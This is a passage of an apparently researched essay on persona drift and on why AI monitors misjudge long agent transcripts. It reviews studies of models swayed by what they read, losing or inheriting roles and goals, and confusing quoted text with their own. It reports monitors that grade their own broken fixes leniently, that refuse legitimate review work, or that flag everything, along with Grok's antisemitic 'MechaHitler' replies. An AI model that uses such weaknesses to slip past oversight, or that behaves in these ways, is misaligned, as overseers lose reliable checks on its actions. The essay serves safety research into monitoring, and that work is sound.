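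In the same experiments, repeated runs ended with similar replies, and so did conversations without assigned sides. A separate clustering score, which can range from −1 to 1, was 0.07 when the researchers grouped final replies by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The models therefore have recognisable ways of ending a conversation, but these overlap heavily. For five of the eight models in this comparison, final replies on different topics were less alike than first replies.

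Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, Grok 4.1 stayed argumentative, and Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, was intense and highly agreeable. None of these end states resembles spiritual bliss, probably in part because the debate format gave the models something to discuss. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 also had only 10 turns per conversation, because of cost.

Models also influenced their partners. This influence is scored as 0 when a model ends where it would with a copy of itself, and 1 when it has moved the whole way towards its partner's usual end point. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku, 0.54 for Gemini Flash and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano, though the last figure appears to rest on a single pairing, with the closely related GPT-4o mini. These scores describe only part of the change, because models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner.

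In some conversations, one model starts to copy the other, which researchers call *echoing*. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suspected that models lose track of who said what. Their models played clients with invented worries and emotions who were talking to an adviser. At intervals, the researchers asked the client about its concerns, feelings and motives, and measured drift as

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

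where cos is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two answers. An answer with the same meaning as the first gives a drift near 0. In one version, the client received an ordinary record of the dialogue with role labels. In the other, the labels were rewritten from the client's own point of view, so that it could tell its own words from its partner's. The words of the conversation didn't change, but drift was lower with the second kind of label for all three models tested, and human checkers found no echoing.

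This seems to conflict with Gemma's equal distress in both formats, but the two experiments changed different things. Soligo and colleagues changed the layout and still told Gemma that the failures were its own. Luo and Laban made it clearer whose words were whose. The results suggest that attribution matters more than layout, which should help a monitor, provided that it keeps track of who said what over a very long transcript.

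### Losing an assigned role

Researchers also often use "persona drift" to mean the fading of a character assigned to a model. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, measured how well such characters last. Seven models, from a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character about its life in some dialogues and made ordinary requests, such as for recipes and travel plans, in others.

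The researchers cut each 100-round dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, starting with an empty history, and asked the same test questions at each point. This let them compare a model's answers after different amounts of the same conversation. Generating a new dialogue for every question would have taken a lot of compute.

The characters faded in both kinds of dialogue, usually faster when the user made ordinary requests. In personality interviews, the models moved from their character's traits towards those of the same model without a character. The longest dialogues stayed well within the models' length limits, so the instructions were still in the context.

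This kind of drift brought a model closer to the Assistant and made it safer in one respect. At first, models in character complied with harmful requests more often than they did by default, but as the dialogue went on, they refused more often and approached their default rate. The emotional and philosophical conversations in Lu and colleagues' study had the opposite effect. Ordinary tasks have a similar influence in both studies, keeping a model near the Assistant if it starts there and drawing it back if it starts elsewhere. Leins and colleagues, who had models simulate students with ADHD, left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found that these hardly drifted. That earlier finding also fits a pull towards the default.

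A role can also disappear abruptly. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered a greeting from its user by referring to Paul as someone else. The agent had just run a series of automatic "heartbeat" checks, and Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that this repetition had gradually weakened the persona. But in 46 tests with Paul's description in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, the agent never lost the role.

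A software fault was the cause. Whenever the program resumed a session, it kept the conversation but dropped Paul's description from the system prompt. When this fault was reproduced, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, compared with none of 20 when the program sent the description every time. Fifteen heartbeats did no more damage than one. Even without the description, the conversation could preserve the role for a while. After a lively exchange with a person instead of the heartbeat, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else.

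Some agents lost the role without visibly changing. When the user's message didn't mention Paul by name, all ten agents without the description replied normally, but when asked who was speaking, all ten said they were Claude. Their ordinary replies hid the change, much as Bing Chat's sensible advice about rakes did, though this result comes from one model in one kind of deployment.

A monitor could stop performing its role while keeping its default persona. For example, after reading a long coding session, it might write a helpful summary or suggest a fix for a failing test instead of judging whether the agent behaved acceptably. A measurement on the Assistant Axis would probably not reveal this, because both a reviewer and a helpful coder lie near the Assistant end.

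### What a monitor is likely to read

Failure loops are probably the most common of these inputs. Coding agents run tests, read the errors and try again, sometimes dozens of times, and a Gemini agent might apologize repeatedly in the transcript. Soligo and colleagues mention press reports of Gemini deleting a whole project after such an episode. A monitor of that session would read both the failures and the distressed replies, the combination that affected Gemma most, but they would be another model's rather than its own. Error messages may also affect a model differently from a user's rejections, since they report a fault but contain no disapproval.

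Agents converse whenever one delegates work to others, so a monitor might read long stretches of agents praising each other or commenting on their conversation. However, the evidence that models influence each other comes from models taking turns in a conversation, which a monitor doesn't do.

Distressed users are more likely to appear in the records of a customer service or companionship agent than in coding sessions. Their messages, like the trauma narratives that GPT-4 read, are first-person accounts of something painful. But a monitor has to answer questions about the agent's conduct rather than about its own feelings, so answering as the narrator would be a much less natural mistake.

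Fiction can turn up in almost any collection of files, for example as dialogue in a game or sample text for testing a program. Clearly framed fiction probably has little effect, as Lampinen and colleagues' science-fiction story suggests. Character prompts for a chatbot product may be riskier because they address the reader directly. A monitor that reads a file beginning "You are a ruthless negotiator" could take on the character, even if nobody meant the file as an attack.

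## Does reading without taking part change a model?

GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it simply read short traumatic narratives. To test much longer texts, Geng and colleagues asked models the same opinion questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of political writing.

### Opinions before and after a long text

The researchers asked the models 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control, abortion and single-use plastics, each requiring a choice between a supporting and an opposing statement. The models read material from publications connected with 14 political and historical topics, half of them conservative and half progressive. The researchers also gave the models small tasks in which choosing one action over another implied a stance, much as choosing a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism.

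Reading was one of several conditions. In the research condition, models searched the web for the same material and took notes on it. In the debate condition, two models argued opposite positions. In the persuasion condition, one model tried to change another's mind over ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of answers or choices that shifted.

| Model | Opinions after reading | Choices after reading | Opinions after research | Opinions after debate |
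| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 23.3% | 10.8% | not tested |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 17.8% | 10.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 1.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 25.6% | 9.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 9.1% | 10.1% | 44.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 15.6% | 5.3% | 24.4% |

Debate changed more opinions than reading did in all four models that did both, and persuasion with facts and data changed GPT-5's opinion on 72.7% of questions. But the comparison is rough because the debates used different questions. The debate questions were moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which models often disagreed, so their answers may have been easier to change. The changes weren't always for the worse. Claude often refused the borderline requests, which made it more likely to convince its partner that they were harmful.

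Some answers might change by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently when asked twice. But GPT-5's answers changed little after research, where chance would have had the same effect, so most of its 13.5% shift after reading probably comes from the text. This argument is weaker for Grok and Claude, whose opinions shifted by more than 10% after research. However, opinions generally moved towards the politics of the text the models had read, which chance wouldn't produce.

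Geng and colleagues had four models read 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of four works to study the effect of length. With the two conservative works, *Mandate for Leadership 2025* and *The Conservative Mind*, reading more generally shifted the models' opinions further, up to 80,000 tokens. With the two progressive works, opinions usually shifted early or not at all. The models' answers leaned progressive to begin with, which left more room to move in the conservative direction. The researchers picked these works because they had already produced visible shifts, so the results don't show what length does in general.

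The models also had to write about what they read. The prompt asked them to summarise the parts that "fully capture the spirit of the document", so each model wrote a faithful and perhaps sympathetic account of the text before giving its opinion again. A monitor that has to summarise a session before judging it would be in a similar position. It's unclear how much of the shift came from reading the text and how much from writing the summary.

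### Learning from a text and being swayed by it

A model can be right to change its answer after reading something. If a book contains good evidence about gun control, the model should take it into account. Likewise, a monitor's verdict should depend on the transcript. Reading causes a problem when it changes something that the text gives no reason to change, such as the monitor's standard for acceptable behaviour.

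Geng and colleagues tested whether relevant arguments caused the shifts by masking the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. In this smaller test, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of questions after reading conservative works, whether or not the 200 closest sentences were masked. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing of a text matters more than specific information in it.

I find this only partly convincing. With three conservative works and ten topics, each percentage appears to rest on about 30 answers. Grok also shifted on 77% of the questions after reading only the ten closest sentences, so a few relevant sentences produced most of the effect. Another possible explanation is that a model asked about abortion right after reading a conservative book answers as if the question were about the book, or in the author's voice.

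*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) removed much of this ambiguity by including tasks with a fixed correct answer. In one, a model had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. It first read a review that discussed only things like the packaging and appearance of one of the products. The reviews more than doubled the probability that the five open models gave to the wrong product. The increase was larger when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 percentage points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points).

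Favourable and unfavourable reviews had similar effects. Praise for the wrong product raised its probability by 19 points, and criticism raised it by 17. A model that was learning from reviews, even badly, shouldn't prefer a product more after reading complaints about it, so most of the effect seems to have come from the mention itself.

The researchers also tested everyday workplace decisions, such as whether to check something once more before going ahead. Accounts of defects and delays made models more cautious on average, and accounts of reliable work made them less so. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about half the time without reading an account, and almost never after reading a negative one. Claude Opus 4.7's choices shifted by about 40 points in each direction. These decisions had no single right answer, and past failures might be a sensible reason for care, so the results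 are weaker evidence of a mistake than the results for product choices. They do show that recent, capable models are still sensitive to what they have just read.

In a third test, passages about unrelated everyday activities made all five open models more willing to accept false claims about wind energy. Acceptance of true statements rose much less, but models already accepted about 89% of those, so there was little room for an increase.

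In the main experiments, the passage arrived in a user's message just before the task. People usually supply a text for a reason, so it might be reasonable for a helpful assistant to treat the passage as relevant. This could explain some of the workplace decisions but not a preference for products that reviewers criticised. When Zheng and colleagues turned on Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, the effect of positive accounts grew by about 24 points. Some of the model's reasoning described the account as limited evidence but still used it to justify the decision.

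Coding transcripts contain many accounts of reliable work, such as passing test results and an agent's cheerful progress reports. These might make a monitor check the next step less closely, even if its persona doesn't change. These experiments didn't test this, and they used passages far shorter than a transcript.

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A model that continues another agent's trajectory is more involved than a reader because it has to act on what it finds. In Menon and colleagues' stock-trading simulation, an agent had to maximise a fund's profits while news and emails pressed it to care about carbon emissions instead. The researchers measured goal drift at each step as

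GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

where *aligned* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *misaligned* is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and *total* is the whole budget. Suppose the fund has $100 million, with $20 million in aligned stocks and $80 million in misaligned ones. Then

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (20 − 80) / 100 = 0.8

When all the money is invested, the score is the share held in misaligned stocks, so 0 means full adherence to the goal and 1 means complete drift.

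The score depends on what a model inherits as well as what it does. Suppose a new model takes over this fund, receives another $10 million in each of ten quarters, and puts all of it into aligned stocks but never sells its existing stocks. Ignoring price changes, the fund ends with $120 million in aligned stocks and $80 million in misaligned ones. Its score is 0.4, which is still far from its goal even though every purchase was correct.

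Something like this happened in a version of the experiment where the goal changed partway through. After a long first phase, most models bought profitable stocks with new money but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the system prompt explicitly told the models to use existing investments too. But a model can fail to sell inherited stocks without adopting the aims of whoever bought them.

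Some models did seem to adopt the earlier agent's outlook. When Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash took over after 30 steps by GPT-4o-mini, they generally moved further from the goal over the next ten steps. In one run, Qwen described a holding as "reinforcing our commitment to sustainability", although its instructions were to ignore emissions. That is the closest this experiment comes to persona drift, because Qwen picked up the earlier agent's outlook along with its portfolio.

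Models that reasoned before acting generally resisted better. The reasoning versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually recognised the right goal but struggled to act on it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, but GPT-5-mini did noticeably worse without the explicit instruction about existing investments. All of these takeovers started from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so a different run might have affected the models differently.

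How closely a model follows its system prompt is a poor guide to whether it will resist a misleading history. Menon and colleagues tested whether the models that recovered were those that give the most weight to their system prompt. They put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it was one of the models most affected by GPT-4o-mini's drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually followed the user, yet it resisted drift better than Qwen in several other tests.

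Inherited drift was also much weaker in another setting, where agents ordered patients in an emergency room queue by whether they had insurance. Only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift after taking over under pressure to rank patients by medical need. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so some inherited mistakes disappear without anyone correcting them.

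It's hard to say whether these takeover results are too pessimistic or too optimistic for a weak monitor, which reads a stronger agent's work instead of taking over a weaker agent's. A monitor doesn't have to continue the work, which should protect it. But a strong agent can give better reasons for a bad decision than GPT-4o-mini could, and a weak reader may be less able to see what is wrong with them.

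### Does quotation protect the reader?

Developers can present a transcript to a monitor as a document inside a user's message. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much this placement matters by having models rate the same action either in a user's message in a new context or as part of their own output. The models often rated it more leniently when it was part of their own output.

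In one test, GPT-5 rated its own attempts to fix software bugs. Its score was the probability that it rated a random working fix above a random broken one, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it saw the fixes in a new context, 0.92 when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated them in a single reply. Compared with the new context, its ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, which makes a reviewer more likely to approve broken fixes.

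Models' bias towards their own work was usually strongest when they had produced the work themselves, but Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 on GPT-5's fixes when the format presented them as Claude's own. Telling a model who had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. By contrast, Gemma's distress was just as strong when researchers pasted its earlier replies into one message. Models' leniency towards their own work and distress over their own failures may depend on different cues.

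These results are fairly reassuring for a monitor that reads another model's transcript in a new context, but less so for some designs that use less compute. For example, a developer might ask the agent itself a follow-up question about its conduct, because this can reuse computation the agent has already done. A monitor that gives running verdicts might also become less likely to revise its earlier ones. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so they didn't test this over a long session.

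Quoting a passage also doesn't stop it from affecting a model. Even when the passage is labelled with its source, the model still has to work out whether it should influence the decision. Zheng and colleagues repeated their workplace decision experiment with the accounts presented as tool output instead of a user's document. Four of the five models still became more cautious after negative accounts and less cautious after positive ones. The fifth, Mistral Small 3.2, became less cautious after negative accounts.

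Warning a model that quoted material is wrong may not stop the material from affecting its answers. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models incorrect solutions to mathematics, science, coding and logic problems, and asked them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models solved the problems from scratch. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 barely changed. Performance still dropped substantially on most of the tests when the prompt explicitly labelled the solution as incorrect.

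The researchers looked more closely at a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24. A solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so they could count how many changes turn one solution into another. After reading a wrong solution, models wrote answers that were closer to it in structure than answers written without it. This result concerns reasoning, not persona, and the models had to solve the puzzle again as well as judge the attempt. But a monitor often has to do some of the same work. To decide whether an agent's explanation is sound, it may need to work out what the agent should have done after it has already read the explanation.

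Models don't reliably separate material they should process from instructions they should follow. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures this by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. None of the models tested did this well. *ASIDE* (2025), which uses the same test with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs, proposes a way to build the separation into the model's architecture instead of relying on the prompt.

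Training can appear to teach a model to distinguish its system prompt from a user's message without doing so. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) describes a model that relied partly on the type of task, rather than on where the text appeared, to tell the two apart. The researchers discovered this by swapping the contents of the system prompt and the user's message. Training on examples that broke the link between task type and role helped considerably.

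A model's internal representation of who is speaking can also depend more on style than on labels. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that, in a harmless conversation about gardening, text written like a model's reasoning still registered as the model's own reasoning when it was labelled as a user's. An agent's transcript can contain many pages of such reasoning, so a monitor might partly process it as its own even when the prompt presents it as a quotation. A transcript may also contain text addressed to its reader, which the monitor should treat as part of the record.

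### Grok and the posts it read

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which can reply to posts on the social network X, took on the tone of users' posts. On 8 July it produced antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI apologised and blamed an update containing outdated code, which it said had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

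A longer extract from the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), shows that besides exposing Grok to these posts, the update instructed it to follow the tone and context of the user's post, and to reply "just like a human" and keep the response engaging. xAI said the instruction about tone and context led Grok to prioritize matching earlier posts in a thread over responding responsibly. It also said the instructions could lead Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances.

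Grok's change of persona was much clearer than a shift in survey answers, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reading alone. Grok had instructions to match what it read, and it was taking part in the thread rather than assessing it. The explanation also comes from the company responsible, and it doesn't show how Grok would have behaved if it had read the same posts without an instruction about tone.

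A prompt might ask a monitor to explain a decision from the agent's point of view, or to write a summary that the agent's team will find natural. Developers are unlikely to ask a monitor to copy an agent's tone directly, but either of these requests gives it a reason to adopt the agent's voice before it has reached a verdict. One could test the effect by giving a monitor the same transcripts with and without such a request, then comparing the tone of its reports and the problems it flags.

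## What goes wrong when models judge long transcripts, and is it persona drift?

Researchers who test monitors on long transcripts generally record scores and verdicts, not the tone or character of what the monitors write, so a monitor's persona could shift during a test without anyone noticing. The monitor could also fail for a more ordinary reason, and the published results are sometimes detailed enough to tell whether it did.

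### Suspicion scores in longer transcripts

In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) had seven Claude models monitor an agent that could read a user's email and make payments for her. The agent had to work out how much she owed each friend and pay them. In the bad transcripts, it also did something she hadn't authorised, such as paying the wrong person. The monitors saw the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning, and rated each transcript from 1 (nothing suspicious) to 5 (extremely suspicious).

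The original transcripts were typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The researchers made longer ones by inserting extra searches of emails and files, and sorted the transcripts into six length groups, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000. They also paired the bad transcripts with harmless versions that lacked only the violation. These pairs show whether a monitor catches bad transcripts only because it flags everything. As *trajectory-judge* (2026) points out, a test without matched pairs can make a judge seem able to detect faults when it can't.

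The main measure in this experiment is the *suspicion gap*:

Δ = (mean score of the bad transcripts) − (mean score of the harmless transcripts)

Some invented scores show how it behaves.

| What the monitor does | Mean score, bad transcripts | Mean score, harmless transcripts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separates them well | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Overlooks the violations | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Suspects everything | 4 | 4 | 0 |
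| Scores everything one point higher | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A gap of zero means that the monitor gives bad and harmless transcripts the same average score, which can happen whether it is too trusting or too suspicious. The gap can also stay the same when the monitor becomes more suspicious of all transcripts, as in the last row, at least until scores reach the top of the scale.

In transcripts longer than about 30,000 tokens, the monitors could score harmless transcripts as high as bad ones, or higher. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between the scores of bad and harmless transcripts was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Yang and colleagues call this paranoia and attribute it to overload. In their view, a model that can't keep track of what happened treats the transcript as suspicious by default or refuses to answer.

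Length explains only part of this, because in two of the four categories of violation, Sonnet 4.5 was poor at telling bad transcripts from harmless ones at every length.

The longer transcripts were also stranger. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the agent's sequence of actions matched the original, with 1 meaning identical. In two categories, this similarity was 0.90 and 1.00 for transcripts of 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, but only 0.53 and 0.55 in the next length group. So the 30,000-token mark is also roughly where the original material ran out and heavy padding began. An agent that spends half its run on searches unrelated to its task looks a little odd. The monitors' scoring guide listed gathering more information than the task needs as a sign of moderate suspicion, although the same prompt included an instruction that reading available information was never suspicious. A monitor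 could give a padded but harmless transcript a 3 by following the guide.

Padding can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4.5's gap also shrank sharply in one category where the transcripts stayed close to the originals. Monitors often refused to judge the transcripts in that category, which is a different problem from padding.

Any persona drift in the monitors would have occurred despite two precautions in the prompt. The prompt described the agent as a qualitatively different AI with different training, which should discourage the monitor from treating the agent's words as its own. It also repeated the request for a verdict after the transcript, so the monitor didn't have to rely entirely on instructions from 50,000 tokens earlier.

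### Refusals to judge

Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any transcript in this category in the four groups up to 40,000 tokens. It refused 80% of those between 40,000 and 50,000 tokens, and about 87% of longer ones. Length didn't cause the refusals, since Haiku refused every transcript even in the shortest group.

According to Yang and colleagues, the monitor refused because it thought it was being asked to help with a financial crime rather than to give a verdict. Refusing to help with a crime is ordinary behaviour for the Assistant persona. Haiku seems to have applied that caution to the wrong request, so its refusals suggest, if anything, that its default persona was intact.

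Refusals can also look like suspicion in the results. In a second design, which separates fact extraction from judgement, the researchers instructed the judge to give a score of 5 whenever the first stage had refused. That rule may be sensible in deployment, where a person can look into the refusal, but someone who later reads the average scores could mistake refusals for alarming findings.

Agents' refusal rates can rise or fall as the context gets longer. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell. The paper's abstract gives about 10% at the longest length, but its results section describes a fall to half the original rate. GPT-5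 refused at a high rate throughout.

Random tokens give a model no evidence for a new character, but this padding did make the agents worse at their tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's dropped to zero. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. An agent that had lost track of its task may have replied that it couldn't help, and the model classifying replies, usually GPT-4.1-nano itself, may have counted this as a refusal. A change in the refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of persona drift. These models were also carrying out tasks rather than judging someone else's work.

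### Monitors that fail only in long sessions

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested monitors on a problem with a known limit on accuracy. An assistant serves many customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail, such as their delivery address. The monitor has to decide whether the assistant's answer came from another customer's data. Xu scores monitors by *balanced accuracy* (BA), the average of the share of leaks they block and the share of harmless sessions they approve. However capable a monitor is, if it sees only one session,

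BA ≤ ½ + ½ TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the probabilities of harmless and leaking transcripts differ. It is 0 when the two are indistinguishable and 1 when no transcript could be of both kinds. If TV is 0.4, for example, even a perfect monitor can't exceed 70%.

In the length test, Xu chose the values so that a leaked address looked exactly like a correct one, so TV was 0 and the limit was 50%. Monitors that saw one session averaged between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length from 2 to 64 turns. Length made no difference to them because the transcript contained no sign of a leak.

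The monitor can solve the task if it also sees a second run of the same request, in which the researcher has changed the other customer's data. If the assistant's answer changes, it must depend on that data. With both runs and an explicit rule for comparing them, seven monitors averaged 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% on sessions of 16 turns.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the monitors, Mistral Small 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect to barely better than chance. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Short-session scores did not predict which monitors would fail, so a developer who tests only on short sessions could choose one that fails on long ones.

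Persona drift is an unlikely explanation for the collapse. The sessions consisted of synthetic tool calls and results, which resemble the coding conversations in which Lu and colleagues' models stayed near the Assistant persona. The monitor's task was also quite mechanical, since it only had to find one value in each run and compare the two. It could fail by not finding the values or by giving the same verdict every time. A monitor that approves every session blocks no leaks and passes all the harmless sessions, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Xu had the monitors return only a short verdict, so there is almost no text in which to look for a change of manner.

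Extreme verdicts also occurred in exchanges of only two lines. Xu gave monitors undecidable cases and let them answer that they couldn't verify the exchange, but they gave that answer only 12.6% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the harmless exchanges, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks. Blanket suspicion like Sonnet's would look like paranoia in a long transcript, but here no long context could have caused it.

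### Finding the step that went wrong

Some judges have to locate an error rather than rate a whole transcript. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) look for the decisive step in failed runs, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Their system maps how each step used earlier ones before it chooses. With GLM-5.2, it found the exact step in 45.8% of runs of 11 to 32 steps, but in 17.2% of runs of 33 to 130 steps. It did better than every other method they tested at both lengths.

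Part of the drop from 45.8% to 17.2% occurs because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter runs and about 1% to 3% of the time in the longer ones. The system beat guessing by a wide margin in both cases, so the drop overstates how much worse its judgement became.

Another comparison in the same work isolates the effect of length better. The full system, which reads long runs in segments with summaries of the rest, found the decisive step in 52.7% of all the runs. When it treated each run as a single segment, it found the step in only 44.6%. Both tests used the same model and the same runs, so the difficulty of the runs can't explain the difference.

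Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges which of two trajectories was better, and accuracy fell sharply for long ones. A judge that is more suspicious in general should mark down both trajectories, which shouldn't affect its choice much, so the fall suggests that the judges had become worse at telling good work from bad. Frontier models also miss more dangerous actions in very long transcripts than in short ones.

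### Worse judgement or a different threshold

A monitor that raises too many alarms may still be able to tell good transcripts from bad ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats these as separate matters. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart, and the *criterion* is how much evidence it needs before it reports a problem. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

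d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flags, and FA is the share of harmless ones it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so z(50%) = 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

Suppose a monitor flags 84% of bad short transcripts and 16% of harmless ones. Its sensitivity d′ is 2 and its criterion c is 0. In long transcripts, it flags 98% of the bad ones and 50% of the harmless ones, so d′ is still about 2 but c has fallen to about −1. The monitor distinguishes bad transcripts from harmless ones as well as before, but it flags more of both, and its balanced accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. If it instead flagged 50% of both, d′ and c would both be 0. It could no longer tell bad transcripts from harmless ones, but it would have no more bias toward flagging than it had on short transcripts.

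*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) proposes that a long record of apparently careful steps could affect a model reviewing another model's work in two ways. It might make errors harder to catch, which would lower sensitivity. It might also make the reviewer more doubtful, which would shift its criterion and lead it to reject more correct work.

Scores from 1 to 5 can help distinguish a shifted threshold from a lost ability to tell bad transcripts from harmless ones, because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains, each level of a rating scale acts as its own threshold. One can count scores of 2 or more as alarms, then scores of 3 or more, and so on. Together, the results give the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a random bad transcript scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Raising every score by the same amount leaves the area unchanged. Yang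 and colleagues calculated it but gave it less weight than the suspicion gap because it doesn't measure paranoia. This makes it useful for diagnosis. If the area stays high while harmless transcripts get higher scores, the threshold has moved, and if it falls towards 0.5, the monitor has lost its ability to tell the transcripts apart.

Judges sometimes err towards leniency rather than suspicion. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models label the steps of agents' runs as correct, neutral or wrong, and compared their labels with human experts' labels. The models were biased towards positive labels. The direction of a judge's errors probably depends a lot on the task and the prompt, and a monitor instructed to catch harm has more reason to be suspicious than a model that grades steps.

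Being more suspicious of longer transcripts can even be reasonable. In Fan and colleagues' data, failed runs were longer than successful ones in three of the four sets of tasks. In GAIA, a set of difficult research questions, failed runs averaged 7.8 steps and successful runs 4.0. A model that has learned this pattern might expect a long run to be worse. That expectation would not help with Yang and colleagues' matched pairs, because the harmless transcripts there are about as long as the bad ones.

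### Four explanations and what they predict

Persona drift is one of at least four reasons a monitor might do badly on a long transcript. A researcher could check three things that should differ depending on the reason.

| Explanation | Scores of harmless transcripts | Factual questions about the transcript | Unrelated questions asked afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost information | Usually low, but higher if the monitor overlooks the text that authorised an action | Wrong or vague answers | Normal answers in the default manner |
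| Shifted threshold | Higher or lower, along with the scores of bad transcripts | Correct answers | Normal answers in the default manner |
| Refusal | No score, or a refusal recorded as a score | Depends on the wording, since a neutral question may get a correct answer | Normal answers in the default manner |
| Persona drift | Depends on the character, for example lower if the monitor sides with the agent and higher if it becomes accusatory | Mostly correct answers, perhaps in another voice | A changed manner, such as stating preferences or copying the agent's tone |

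The scores that models give harmless transcripts are the easiest of these to collect and the least useful for identifying drift. If drift can raise or lower scores, almost any result is consistent with it. A researcher would have to specify in advance what character the model is expected to drift into, for instance by predicting that a monitor will take on the agent's voice and become more lenient.

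Factual questions are more useful, but correct answers don't rule out explanations other than persona drift. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. It fell similarly when the evidence came immediately before the question. A monitor might therefore quote the decisive line correctly and still reason about it badly, without any change of persona.

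The most direct test for persona drift is to ask the monitor questions unrelated to the transcript. If it has only lost a detail or lowered its threshold, it should answer a question about its favourite programming language much as it would in a new conversation. The comparison would need neutral filler of equal length, as in Ding and colleagues' study. None of the experiments on long transcripts described here included such questions, so none can show that persona drift caused a failure.

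Some failures have a better explanation than persona drift. Haiku's refusals began in the shortest transcripts and fit its default persona. Much of the drop in accuracy at locating the exact error comes from the larger number of steps, and Deng and colleagues' comparison of segmented and whole runs suggests that models have difficulty with long inputs. The two monitors that collapsed in Xu's test may have lost track of the values or settled on a fixed verdict, but the balanced accuracy figures can't show which.

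The shrinking suspicion gap is harder to explain. Lost information may contribute, but the models could apparently still find the relevant facts. When Yang and colleagues told them exactly which fact to extract from the full transcript, and had a separate prompt judge the result, the gap above 50,000 tokens recovered to more than 1.5 for most categories. Knowing what to look for may have helped most. In Xu's two-line exchanges, a single sentence about what to check raised the average accuracy of seven monitors from 58.9% to 83.8% on leaks that should have been obvious.

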